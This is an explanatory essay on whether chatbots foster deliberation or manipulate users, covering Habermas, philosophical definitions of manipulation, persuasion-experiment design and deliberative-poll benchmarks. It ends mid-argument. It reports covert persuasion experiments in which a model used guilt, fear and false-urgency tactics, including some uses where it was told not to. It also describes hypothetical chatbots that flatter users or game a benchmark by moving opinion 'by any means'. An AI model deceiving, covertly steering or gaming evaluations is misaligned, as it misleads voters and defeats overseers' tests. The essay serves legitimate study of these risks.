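# Whether language models support deliberation or manipulation, and what decides which

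## Two uses of speech, and the parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is a service that lets people converse with a large language model, a computer system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. People ask chatbots political questions, and scholars disagree about whether these conversations support deliberation or amount to manipulation. Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against a view while remaining open to changing one's mind. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Some writers hold that the way language models are built determines which of the two a chatbot does, while others hold that its purpose, instructions and setting determine this.

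Suppose a town will soon vote on raising its school tax by 10 percent to pay for a reading specialist, and a voter asks a chatbot whether that is a good idea. The chatbot could work out what the increase would cost the household, explain what a reading specialist does, give the opponents' best objection and ask the voter how much each consideration matters. Or it could argue for a yes vote from start to finish and, without saying anything false, leave out that the school can already afford the post.

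### Communicative and strategic action

Much of the debate borrows its vocabulary from Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher and sociologist whose *Theory of Communicative Action* appeared in 1981. He calls speech communicative action when it aims at an understanding that others accept for reasons they can question. Strategic action is speech or conduct aimed at getting a chosen result from another person, openly or covertly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* illustrates both with a snowy rural road. Neighbours talk, discover that they all want the road cleared, and agree to take turns. A rich recluse who also wants it cleared phones the mayor and hints that a campaign donation depends on it, with no interest in whether the mayor finds the request reasonable.

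A strategic actor enters a conversation with a goal that nothing said in it can change. People acting communicatively may also want something badly, but a better argument can change their minds. So speech can take a side without being strategic. The school-tax example comes from a Tufts University teaching page on Habermas, in which a speaker at a community meeting argues for the tax rise. This is communicative action as long as the speaker wants the others to agree freely, on the merits. The page classes "selective arguments and evidence" as strategic, along with threats and payments. By that standard, the chatbot's second answer is strategic because of what it leaves out. A chatbot that argued for a yes vote, answered the voter's objections and dropped a point when it failed would be much closer to the speaker at the meeting.

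According to Habermas, anyone who speaks to reach an understanding implicitly vouches that the statement is true, that it is appropriate, and that the speaker is sincere. He calls these validity claims. The speaker at the meeting vouches for the truth of several statements, including that a 10 percent rise is both necessary and sufficient to hire the specialist and that the town has the legal authority to levy it. The speaker also claims that the specialist is worth the money, and claims to really want the change. A neighbour can question any of these claims. Perhaps the existing budget covers the post, or lower taxes would do the town more good, or the speaker is courting popularity. Once someone objects, the speaker is obliged to give reasons, and Habermas calls the argument that follows discourse.

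Of the three, truth is the easiest to apply to the chatbot, since the voter can look up the school's budget. Appropriateness applies both to the proposal, where the issue is whether a specialist is worth the tax, and to the act of speaking. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes the second as a claim to be "socially appropriate or right". A canvasser may press for a yes, but a service that offers itself as an explainer and then presses for a yes breaks the norms of that role, even if everything it says is accurate.

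Sincerity is harder, because it is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot really to want a tax rise. Some writers conclude that language models cannot make validity claims at all. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), a paper on how models change register under observation, avoids the difficulty by classing a model's behaviour as strategic according to its function, whether or not the model has the mental states that Habermas presupposes in human actors. That suits experimenters, who can observe only behaviour, but it leaves open whose strategy it is. The voter can still ask the organisation behind the chatbot an ordinary question about sincerity, namely whether the service does what the organisation presents it as doing.

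The count of three claims is open to dispute. Legewie's lecture for social researchers, *The Theory of Communicative Action*, adds intelligibility as a fourth, and an answer so long that the voter gives up would fail on that claim before anyone questioned its truth. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports the philosopher Andreas Dorschel's objection that a listener might reject an utterance for its volume or style, and judges Habermas's argument for exactly three claims to be question-begging. The three claims still work well enough as a checklist of ways to challenge a chatbot's answer, even without proof that there are exactly three.

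### Open and concealed strategy

Strategic action can be open or concealed. It is open when everyone involved can see that it is strategic. When a buyer haggles with a car dealer, each knows the other wants the better deal, and neither feels deceived. Announced advocacy is also open. If the Yes campaign puts a chatbot on its website under its own name, and the chatbot argues only for a yes, voters can discount its output as they would a leaflet.

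If the same chatbot, word for word, were on a site that calls itself a neutral voter guide, its strategy would be concealed. In Legewie's summary, a person acting this way pretends to be seeking understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a lie succeeds only if the listener first accepts the statement as true, and the disguised campaign chatbot likewise persuades partly because the voter believes it is explaining. Habermas built on this observation to argue that all strategic use of language is parasitic on communicative use, a much larger claim that the voter guide example does not depend on. Most commentators think he failed to prove it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though Joseph Heath has offered a different argument for a similar conclusion.

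People can conceal what they are doing without meaning to. Habermas distinguished manipulation, in which one party deceives another about what they are doing, from what he called systematically distorted communication, in which a party deceives themselves. Gross (2010), in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, gives the example of American physicians who tend to prescribe the drugs that companies promote to them, without recognising their bias. Similarly, a chatbot operator's staff might sincerely believe the service is neutral even though the answers they approved during training all lean one way. Evidence that nobody meant to steer the voter would then be little help in deciding whether the chatbot did so.

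Strategic action can also be legitimate. Habermas thought modern societies could not run on communicative action alone, and that its demands could properly be relaxed in markets and state bureaucracies. A tax office's chatbot that tells a household whether it qualifies for a rebate need not open a discussion, because the law either applies or does not. Critics have added that strategic action need not be selfish, though Habermas tended to assume it was. Ellmers (2021), in *Von der Geschichtsphilosophie zur Formalpragmatik*, argues that some situations call for pursuing altruistic ends strategically. For example, if an operator sets up a chatbot to persuade people with chest pain to call an ambulance, its objective is fixed, but few people would object.

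A lively exchange does not prove communicative action either. In *Reason and Communication*, Fuchs imagines someone sending an anonymous death threat online and the victim replying that the police now know. The two understand each other perfectly. Habermas would class the threat as strategic language and deny that it is communicative, while Fuchs still considers it communication, of an instrumental sort. Under either label, a chatbot can understand a voter's questions and respond to each one while working towards a result that someone fixed beforehand.

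The standard for a helpful chatbot should not be too high. In later work, Habermas distinguished a strong form of communicative action, which seeks agreement on shared norms and goals, from a weak form, an exchange of reasons aimed at mutual understanding. The weak form is enough if the voter comes away understanding the proposal and the case against it, even if the voter and the chatbot don't agree that the specialist is worth the money. Real conversations also mix the types, as Legewie stresses, so the practical question about a given chatbot is usually how much of each type its conversations contain.

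### The layers of a chatbot

Several groups of people, often in different organisations, make the choices that shape a chatbot's answer, including any strategic aim behind it.

The most basic part of a chatbot is the network, a fixed arrangement of calculations containing a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all well-known language models use a version of the transformer, an arrangement in which the calculations for each piece of text use information from other pieces around it. A model's name often includes its number of parameters. For example, Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion.

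A new network produces gibberish. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragments that actually came next more probable. The result is a system that continues text. Given the voter's question about the school tax, it might answer, or it might add four more questions, as if continuing a list from a local newspaper.

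Post-training turns that text predictor into an assistant or gives it a particular aim. Developers typically start by training the model to imitate example conversations. Then, in one common method, people pick the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the reward, the score that the first model is then trained to increase. The reward can also be based on something other than human approval. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, converted datasets of people persuading one another into practice environments and trained models there by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Even small models became significantly more persuasive.

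The remaining layers are added when someone puts the finished model to use. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see. A designer builds the interface, which determines the label on the page, whether the answer links to its sources, and what the chatbot knows about the user. The organisation behind both wants something from the service, such as votes, subscriptions or well-informed citizens. Any of these layers could bias the answer about the school tax.

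| Layer | How it could tilt the answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Network and size | A small model misses a flaw in the campaign's arithmetic | Construction |
| Pretraining | The text contains far more argument for one side | Construction |
| Post-training | Raters preferred answers that agreed with the person asking | In between |
| System prompt | The operator tells the model to argue for a yes | Deployment |
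| Interface | The page calls a campaign tool a neutral guide | Deployment |
| Organisation's purpose | The operator earns money or votes from one result | Deployment |

Construction means what the developer fixes before anyone uses the model, namely its network, its size and the kind of training that produced it. Deployment means everything that someone chooses when putting a trained model to use, including instructions, interface, audience and purpose. Post-training has features of both. It is finished before the voter types anything and the voter cannot undo it, as with construction, but somebody chooses its aim and could choose another for the same network, as with deployment. Cheng and You's small models became more persuasive when the reward changed, while their size stayed the same. An organisation can also take a model that another company has already post-trained and change its parameters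 by training it further for the organisation's own purpose.

Writers who blame a model's "architecture" often mean more than the arrangement of the network, which is what engineers mean by the word. For example, the complaint that chatbots flatter people because they learned from human approval is about post-training. If it is correct, a developer could address it by changing the reward and keeping the transformer. A complaint about next-word prediction is about pretraining and would be much harder to address.

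A study of online argument shows that telling the layers apart in practice takes some care. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, all since superseded, wrote counter-arguments to these posts. Automatic classifiers scored each text for nine social signals, such as knowledge, conflict and trust. Nearly every model-written reply expressed trust in the poster, often with an opening like the paper's title. Among the human comments that had earned a delta, trust was the second-rarest of the nine signals.

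Dönmez and Falenska attribute the models' manner to training on human preferences. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot establish it. They told all three models that they had one chance to change the poster's view, and this shared instruction could also explain the shared manner. They also did not compare any model with its version before post-training. The study provides some evidence about model size as well. When choosing their models, the researchers ran argument-quality classifiers on replies to 50 posts. The scores of the Llama-2 chat models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters did not differ significantly, and the newer Llama-3 chat models scored substantially lower. A small sample graded automatically is thin evidence, but it does not support the idea that a larger model in the same family argues better.

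### How persuasion experiments measure change

In the research literature, persuasion means any attempt to change a belief or attitude by communication, fair or unfair. In the standard experiment, researchers recruit several hundred or several thousand people and ask each how much they agree with a statement, such as "The town should raise the school tax by 10 percent", on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to discuss the tax with a chatbot (the treatment group) or to have a conversation of similar length about something irrelevant, such as gardening (the control group). Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

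Random assignment is there because people who choose to talk to a chatbot about taxes may differ from people who do not. With large groups, chance spreads such differences about evenly. The control conversation deals with another problem, which is that answers drift anyway. People think again when they see a question twice, or guess what the researchers hope to find. So the estimate of the chatbot's effect is a difference between two changes:

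effect = (treatment group's average after − before) − (control group's average after − before)

Suppose the treatment group goes from 48 to 57 and the control group from 48 to 50. The chatbot's effect is then 9 − 2 = 7 points. Many studies adjust statistically for each person's first answer, which gives a more precise estimate of the same effect.

Researchers often report such results in percentage points. A percentage point is one step on a 100-point scale, which is different from a percentage change. If support for the tax rises from 40 percent of voters to 44 percent, it has risen by 4 percentage points but by 10 percent. On the agreement scale, average agreement could shift by 7 points because everyone moved by 7, or because one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest not at all, so a 7-point shift does not mean that 7 voters in 100 changed sides.

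Other studies report effects in standard deviations, so that results from scales of different lengths can be compared. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If it is 28 points in the school-tax experiment, an effect of 7 points is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the original answers to above about 60 percent of them. On a question that divides people bitterly, the same 7 points would be a smaller fraction of a standard deviation, because answers spread more widely.

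What an experiment can show depends on its comparison group. Dönmez and Falenska describe a 2023 trial by Bai and colleagues in which participants read policy commentaries written by either people or language models, and the two kinds shifted support for the policies about equally. Comparing a model's text with a human's tests whether the model is more persuasive than a person, but measuring how much either one changes people's views requires a group that read neither. To learn which layer of a chatbot is responsible for an effect, researchers have to vary that layer alone. They can give half the participants a model instructed to explain both sides and the other half the same model instructed to get them to agree, and any difference beyond chance then comes from the instructions. Comparing two companies' chatbots is much less informative, since they may differ in every layer.

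Some studies never measure whether anyone changed their mind. In Dönmez and Falenska's final test, crowdworkers compared the model-written arguments with human comments that had earned a delta, meaning they had changed the poster's mind. In 83 percent of cases, the crowdworkers judged the model's argument more likely to change the poster's view. But they were guessing about someone else's reaction, and no poster ever saw the models' arguments.

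Even an accurate measurement of attitude change doesn't show how the change came about. A 7-point shift towards the school tax looks the same in the data whether the chatbot explained what a reading specialist does or omitted that the school could already afford one. Good deliberation may leave average support unchanged if as many voters move against the tax as towards it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to check the chatbot's claims for accuracy and omissions, and test whether voters can now state the case against their own view.

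## Telling manipulation from fair persuasion

To check a chatbot's answers for unfair influence, a researcher needs a standard of fairness. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, offers one that many people would accept. Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. This distinction works well for outright lies, but less well for the chatbot that argues truthfully for the school tax and leaves out that the school can already afford a reading specialist, because the voter can inspect only the reasons the chatbot gives.

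Philosophers have tried to draw the line more exactly, and Robert Noggle surveys their attempts in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026). In his opening example, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

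### What makes influence manipulative

Defining manipulation as deception has two problems, even if deception includes true statements that suggest something false. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will. The definition leaves out Irving's nagging and sulking, which work even when Tonya believes nothing false. It also includes trickery that nobody minds, such as misdirection in a football match.

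Some influences produce false beliefs without making any claim. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, imagines a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers come to think, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. The company has not lied, since a pill has to be some colour. Cohen argues that manipulation makes a person's judgement work badly, whereas deception gives bad information to judgement that is working well. A chatbot's confident tone might similarly make a weak argument seem strong.

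Noggle's own early account, from 1996, broadened deception into trickery. On this view, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind, which could be a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. This broader account covers guilt trips and would cover a chatbot that keeps returning to one struggling child whenever the voter asks about the budget, but it still excludes nagging. To apply it, someone also has to decide how much worry about children's reading is suitable, and philosophers disagree about whether a state of mind has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion.

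Another common definition, that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, is either too narrow or too broad, depending on how it is read. Taken literally, it fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message that viewers never notice makes them want a drink, but it excludes nearly all other manipulation, including every one of Irving's tactics. If it instead covers any influence that isn't rational, then graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets count as manipulative, and so does dressing smartly for an interview.

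In 2019, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed an intermediate definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the effects of wording. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent survive it than when told that 10 percent die, and few would notice that the wording had influenced them. But the definition again leaves out nagging, because people can easily tell when they are being nagged.

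Defenders of such wording sometimes reply that a doctor has to present the figure one way or the other. The same could be said of a chatbot, which has to put some argument first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of a crowded subway train to counter this defense. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door on the way to the interview. Likewise, a chatbot's operator has to select and order facts, but is still answerable for selecting them to produce a yes vote.

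On another account, manipulation involves hidden aims rather than hidden influence. According to the philosopher Radim Belohrad, a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. This is close to what Habermas called concealed strategic action. Belohrad's account leaves out the teenager who nags for a new phone, whose aim is obvious. As a complete definition, it would also count a shop assistant who gives accurate, thorough advice while quietly hoping for a commission as a manipulator.

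The nagging teenager fits better with accounts based on pressure or weakness. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that manipulators either deceive people or play on some supposed weakness. In an example from medical ethics, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. But it is hard to decide what counts as a weakness. Putting a nervous guest at ease plays on one too, and hardly anyone would object. In a 2025 book, Cohen accepts that such cases are manipulation and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. Rudinow's definition also doesn't explain why deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses, which are rather different, both count as manipulation.

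Noggle's more recent answer, also from 2025, is that trickery and pressure both lead people into mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is disputed. A parent who buys the phone to get a quiet house may be making a sensible trade.

All of these accounts began with human manipulators, and most assume that manipulation is intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an algorithm that tests versions of a web page and keeps whichever one gets more votes for a candidate. It could easily settle on a page that people would call manipulative if a person had designed it, though nobody intended the result. Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, deals with this by defining manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and is indifferent to whether it shows people good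 reasons. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that this indifference can lie in what a website's design does, whatever anyone intended. The definition fits a chatbot whose training rewards agreement regardless of how it comes about. It also covers open nagging, though it seems to count wearing a suit to an interview as manipulation too.

Tarsney judges a statement by its effect on the audience, whatever the speaker's state of mind. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. The standard is people's own considered views because Tarsney doesn't want AI developers deciding what everyone ought to think. If the test were whether people reached the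 right conclusion, a chatbot that hid a vaccine's side effects to get them there would pass.

### From definition to measurement

Developers need a definition that they can apply to text. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, mostly from Google DeepMind, combine several of the ideas above. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

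1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine people's independence of mind or the quality of their decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output also meets the first condition, but by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The word "likely" replaces any reference to the system's intent. The last condition is also important, because putting the main point first exploits a mental shortcut too, but usually helps the reader.

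El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Fair persuasion can have a harmful outcome, as when someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. An unfair process can also leave the outcome unchanged, as it would if a chatbot bullied a voter into the choice the voter would have made anyway. The researchers concentrate on process, partly because people agree more readily about which methods are unfair than about which results are bad.

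The researchers admit that the line between the two kinds of persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. The researchers' definitions also overlap. An answer made up of relevant facts from one side fits their description of rational persuasion, but they list "cherry-picking" as a mechanism that contributes to harmful persuasion.

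The overlap affected a large experiment two years later. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model since superseded, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy part, the model had a covert goal of winning people over to one side. The researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics with some participants. With others, they left the tactics out of the instructions and forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A second language model then searched the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the first model had been told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it hadn't.

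The figure of 8.8 percent measures how often a covert advocate used certain crude methods, so the other 91.2 percent weren't necessarily fair. Cherry-picking isn't among the eight tactics, although the experiment called for one-sided argument throughout. If manipulation is defined by hidden aims, every reply in both groups was manipulative, because participants didn't know what the model was trying to achieve.

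Those methods don't seem to have been necessary. Both versions of the model changed views on public policy more often than a set of one-sided information cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. Across the study, how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict its success. In the finance experiments, however, the model instructed to manipulate strengthened existing beliefs in more people, so the tactics may matter in some settings.

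### Four hard cases

The accounts differ most over influence that involves no lies or bullying. Four versions of the school-tax chatbot illustrate this, and each tells the voter only true things about the tax.

- **One-sided truths:** A website that calls itself a neutral voter guide gives only the facts that favour a yes, and omits that the school can already afford the post.
- **Announced advocate:** The Yes campaign offers a chatbot under its own name that argues only for a yes.
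- **Slipped-in arguments:** A parent asks a homework chatbot for reading exercises. Its operator has instructed it to work in sound arguments for hiring a specialist, and the parent doesn't know.
- **Flood of claims:** A chatbot answers the voter's question with forty claims, complete with figures and references. The voter has ten minutes.

The table gives the most natural reading of each account, though defenders of each might argue with some of the entries.

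| Is it manipulation because of... | One-sided truths | Announced advocate | Slipped-in arguments | Flood of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception? | Yes, since the guide implies a full picture | No | About the purpose, not the tax | No |
| Hidden influence? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Exploited weakness? | Yes, if it relies on ignorance | No | Yes, if it relies on a lowered guard | Yes |
| Hidden aims? | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the aim is hidden |
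| Effect on considered views? | Yes, if the omission matters | Yes, if an omission matters | No, if the arguments hold up | Only if it misleads |

One-sided truths are the easiest case to judge, at least on a site that promises neutrality, because voters reasonably assume that a neutral guide mentions anything important. Tarsney describes a similar case, in which a news channel reports one accurate story after another about crimes by members of a particular group, implying that the group is unusually criminal without saying so. Every answer omits something, so the test has to be whether the omission matters. Leaving out whether the school can pay for the post matters because that information would change many voters' minds.

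A voter could try to expose the omission by asking the chatbot whether an impartial auditor would consider its last answer misleading. Evans and colleagues suggested questions like this in 2021, assuming that the system avoids statements it should recognise as probably false. Tarsney thinks the idea is useful but not enough. Some people won't think to ask, and a capable system might discourage them from asking or find an accurate answer that still misleads.

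Nearly every account treats an advocate who announces their aim as a fair persuader. In ordinary life this seems right, because people expect a lawyer to argue for the client and adjust for it. Tarsney's test is stricter. When a campaign's chatbot announces its aim, voters learn that something may be missing, but not what. If a voter ends up with a view that full information would overturn, the chatbot has misled them, even though it announced its aim. Tarsney argues that society can tolerate slanted advocacy among humans because people are used to it and roughly equal in their ability to argue. Both conditions are harder to meet when an AI system produces personalised arguments for millions of voters at once. The label is therefore a better defence where voters can easily hear a comparable case from the other side.

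The verdicts almost reverse when the chatbot slips in arguments. The parent can see and judge each argument, and if the arguments hold up, the parent may come away better informed and the chatbot passes Tarsney's test. Most parents, including those who voted yes, would still feel used if they discovered the chatbot's aim, because they came for reading exercises and had no reason to be on their guard. In Habermas's terms, the chatbot's arguments might be true while its conduct was neither appropriate to its role nor sincere. A covert persuasion experiment that researchers ran on an online forum provoked much the same complaint. An account based only on what people end up believing or choosing can't explain this complaint, so hidden aims need to count separately.

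The flood of claims is the hardest case, partly because giving people plenty of evidence is usually good. Simon reports that models are most persuasive when they pack their answers with facts. El-Sayed and colleagues briefly discuss a similar case, in which arguments use a language or technical vocabulary that the audience can't understand, and they regard this as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The flood of claims differs because the voter understands all forty claims but can't check them.

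Suppose the chatbot got four of the forty claims wrong, and the voter has time to check four at random. The chance that all four are correct is 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37, or about 64 percent. So a conscientious voter would probably find no errors and might reasonably trust the rest.

Readers can't check most of a good textbook either, but textbooks aren't manipulative. They have editors and reviewers, and an author who wants the reader to understand. A chatbot that explains which few claims the conclusion depends on, and where to check them, is helping the voter reason. If its operator chose forty claims because forty persuade better than four, whether or not anyone can follow them, the operator was indifferent, in Klenk's sense, to the voter's reasons. Unfortunately, the two answers might contain the same facts.

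No account handles all four cases well. Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation has no strict definition, only typical features that a case can have to varying degrees. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests a more practical approach of identifying the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. For the school-tax chatbots, the relevant features are a missing fact, a concealed purpose and an answer too long to check. An outsider could discover the missing fact and the answer's length by reading the conversation, but might need the operator's instructions to discover the purpose.

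### Deliberative polls as a standard

Tarsney's test depends on what voters would think with full information and time to reflect. Nobody can create those conditions perfectly, but researchers could approximate them with real people, for example in a deliberative poll.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it properly. The organisers ask a random, representative sample of citizens for their opinions on a set of proposals, then give them all briefing materials that experts have vetted for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in structured small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. The organisers then ask participants for their opinions again. Average opinion often moves substantially, and participants usually know more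 at the end.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a benchmark that uses these shifts as a standard for comparing chatbots. If conversations with a chatbot move opinion in the same directions as a deliberative poll, that would be initial evidence that the chatbot's influence is desirable. A large mismatch would be a reason to investigate.

They give three reasons for trusting the polls. People who disagree about a wealth tax might still agree that balanced materials and open discussion are a fair way to reconsider it, so the standard doesn't require anyone to settle the right answer first. The process also exposes participants to facts and objections they would otherwise have missed. Finally, participants who change their minds probably do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse.

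These reasons are good but not conclusive. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that nobody can do this with complete neutrality. They also point out that the method grew out of Western liberal democracy, and that polls go out of date. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

The data came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three were from the America in One Room series and covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and how elections are run. The fourth, which Meta sponsored, was about how AI chatbots should behave. Across 12 topics, the polls supplied 65 proposals, such as taxing capital gains like wages or making federal election day a national holiday.

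In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their opinions on the proposals in one topic, talked with a chatbot, and then gave their opinions again. A computer randomly assigned each person to a topic and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Three-quarters of the participants were to discuss their topic with the chatbot, while the control group talked to it about travel.

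The researchers wanted to measure the models as they normally behave, so in the system prompt for the policy discussions they instructed the model only to conceal its name and maker. Participants saw a suggested opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner and help them explore their views. Most took the task seriously, sending 6.6 messages on average over about ten minutes.

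The travel conversation was particularly important because half of the topics concerned chatbots, and just using one for ten minutes could change someone's opinion about how chatbots should behave. If so, people who had only discussed holidays would also change their opinions on those topics.

### What the comparison found

About 44 percent of people in the policy discussions said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction and include ordinary drift.

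The researchers calculated the average change in support for each proposal in the conversations and in the polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, both for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

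Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of an association in the control group, who had talked about travel (p-values of 0.46 and 0.26). They conclude that discussing the issue produced the match, not merely using a chatbot or thinking about the questions again. This is the most plausible reading, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the control group was only a third as large as the discussion group, which made its averages noisier and a real association harder to detect. Testing directly whether the association differs between the groups would be more convincing than finding it significant in only one.

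The conversations reproduced only some of the polls' effects. In the polls, people's opinions moved closer together, and the standard deviation of their answers fell by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations it rose, by 0.11 points on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The increase from before to after the conversations was significant (p < 0.01), but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that discussing policy with a chatbot makes opinions diverge.

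The results for the gap between the parties were similar. In the deliberative polls, the difference between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). In the conversations it hardly changed, rising by 0.03 (p = 0.71). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it calls for some caution. They suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, whereas poll participants met people who disagreed with them, but their data can't confirm this. A simpler possibility is that a private conversation with a chatbot includes nobody from the other party, even if the chatbot is frank.

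The six models had very similar effects on opinions. In tests on each of the 12 topics, no difference between models remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Participants did notice differences in manner, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities. The similar effects are weak evidence that a model's construction makes little difference to its influence, because large language models are built in similar ways, with much of the same training text, and all six worked under the same minimal instructions. The researchers note that the shifts in opinion were modest compared with those in earlier studies where models were told to persuade.

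### Whether a manipulative chatbot could pass

Hewitt and colleagues caution that even if a chatbot and a deliberative poll move opinion in the same direction, they may do so in quite different ways. The benchmark compares where people end up, so it has the same weakness that slipped-in arguments exposed in Tarsney's test.

A made-up example shows what a manipulative system could achieve. Suppose a town holds a deliberative poll on five proposals, and residents then discuss the proposals with three different chatbots. The numbers are average changes in support on a scale from 0 to 10. The last row gives the correlation with the poll, a measure of how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1.

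| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Chatbot that explains both sides | Chatbot that lies in the poll's direction | Chatbot that steers only on the school tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer library hours | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Cycle lanes | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| School tax | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Parking fees | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Stadium subsidy | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
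| Correlation with poll | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The lying chatbot matches the poll as closely as the honest one, and it also matches the size of the poll's shifts, which the honest chatbot doesn't. Its developer could get this result by training it on the poll's results and rewarding it for moving people towards them by any means. Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target. Once a developer does so, a high score is no longer evidence that people changed their minds for good reasons.

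The chatbot that steers only on the school tax is a more realistic worry, because its operator wants one result and has no reason to interfere with the rest. The correlation falls only from 1.00 to 0.87, and a single steered answer would usually be even harder to see among 65 proposals than among five. Examining the proposals one by one could reveal the steering, because the chatbot moved opinion on the tax by half a point and the poll didn't move it at all. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large individual mismatches, and say that some should cause particular concern, such as those that benefit the company behind the model.

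A chatbot that flatters people by giving them more reasons for whatever they already believe might also do well. Supporters and opponents would move in opposite directions, and these movements could cancel out, leaving the averages close to the poll's. But the spread of opinion would rise, so it was sensible to measure spread as well as averages. A rise in spread is only a warning sign, though, because honest information can also lead people with different values to opposite conclusions.

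An honest system can also fail the benchmark. If an important fact emerged after the poll, a chatbot that mentioned it might move opinion in the opposite direction from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model could sometimes influence people better than a deliberative poll does, and that penalising it for this would be wrong.

A good score also applies only to a model under the instructions it was tested with. The researchers tested six models with almost no system prompt, but the Yes campaign could instruct any of them to argue for the tax. Anyone checking whether a voter guide is fair therefore has to test the guide itself, with its operator's instructions in place. Most local questions also have no deliberative poll to compare the guide with. The town could hold its own poll, or check the guide against a list of the facts that informed people on both sides consider important.

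## The argument that a language model cannot take part in deliberation

Testing a voter guide's answers makes sense only if good answers are enough. Some philosophers and social scientists who draw on Habermas deny this. They argue that a chatbot cannot take part in deliberation, however good its answers are, because no speaker stands behind them. The argument runs as follows:

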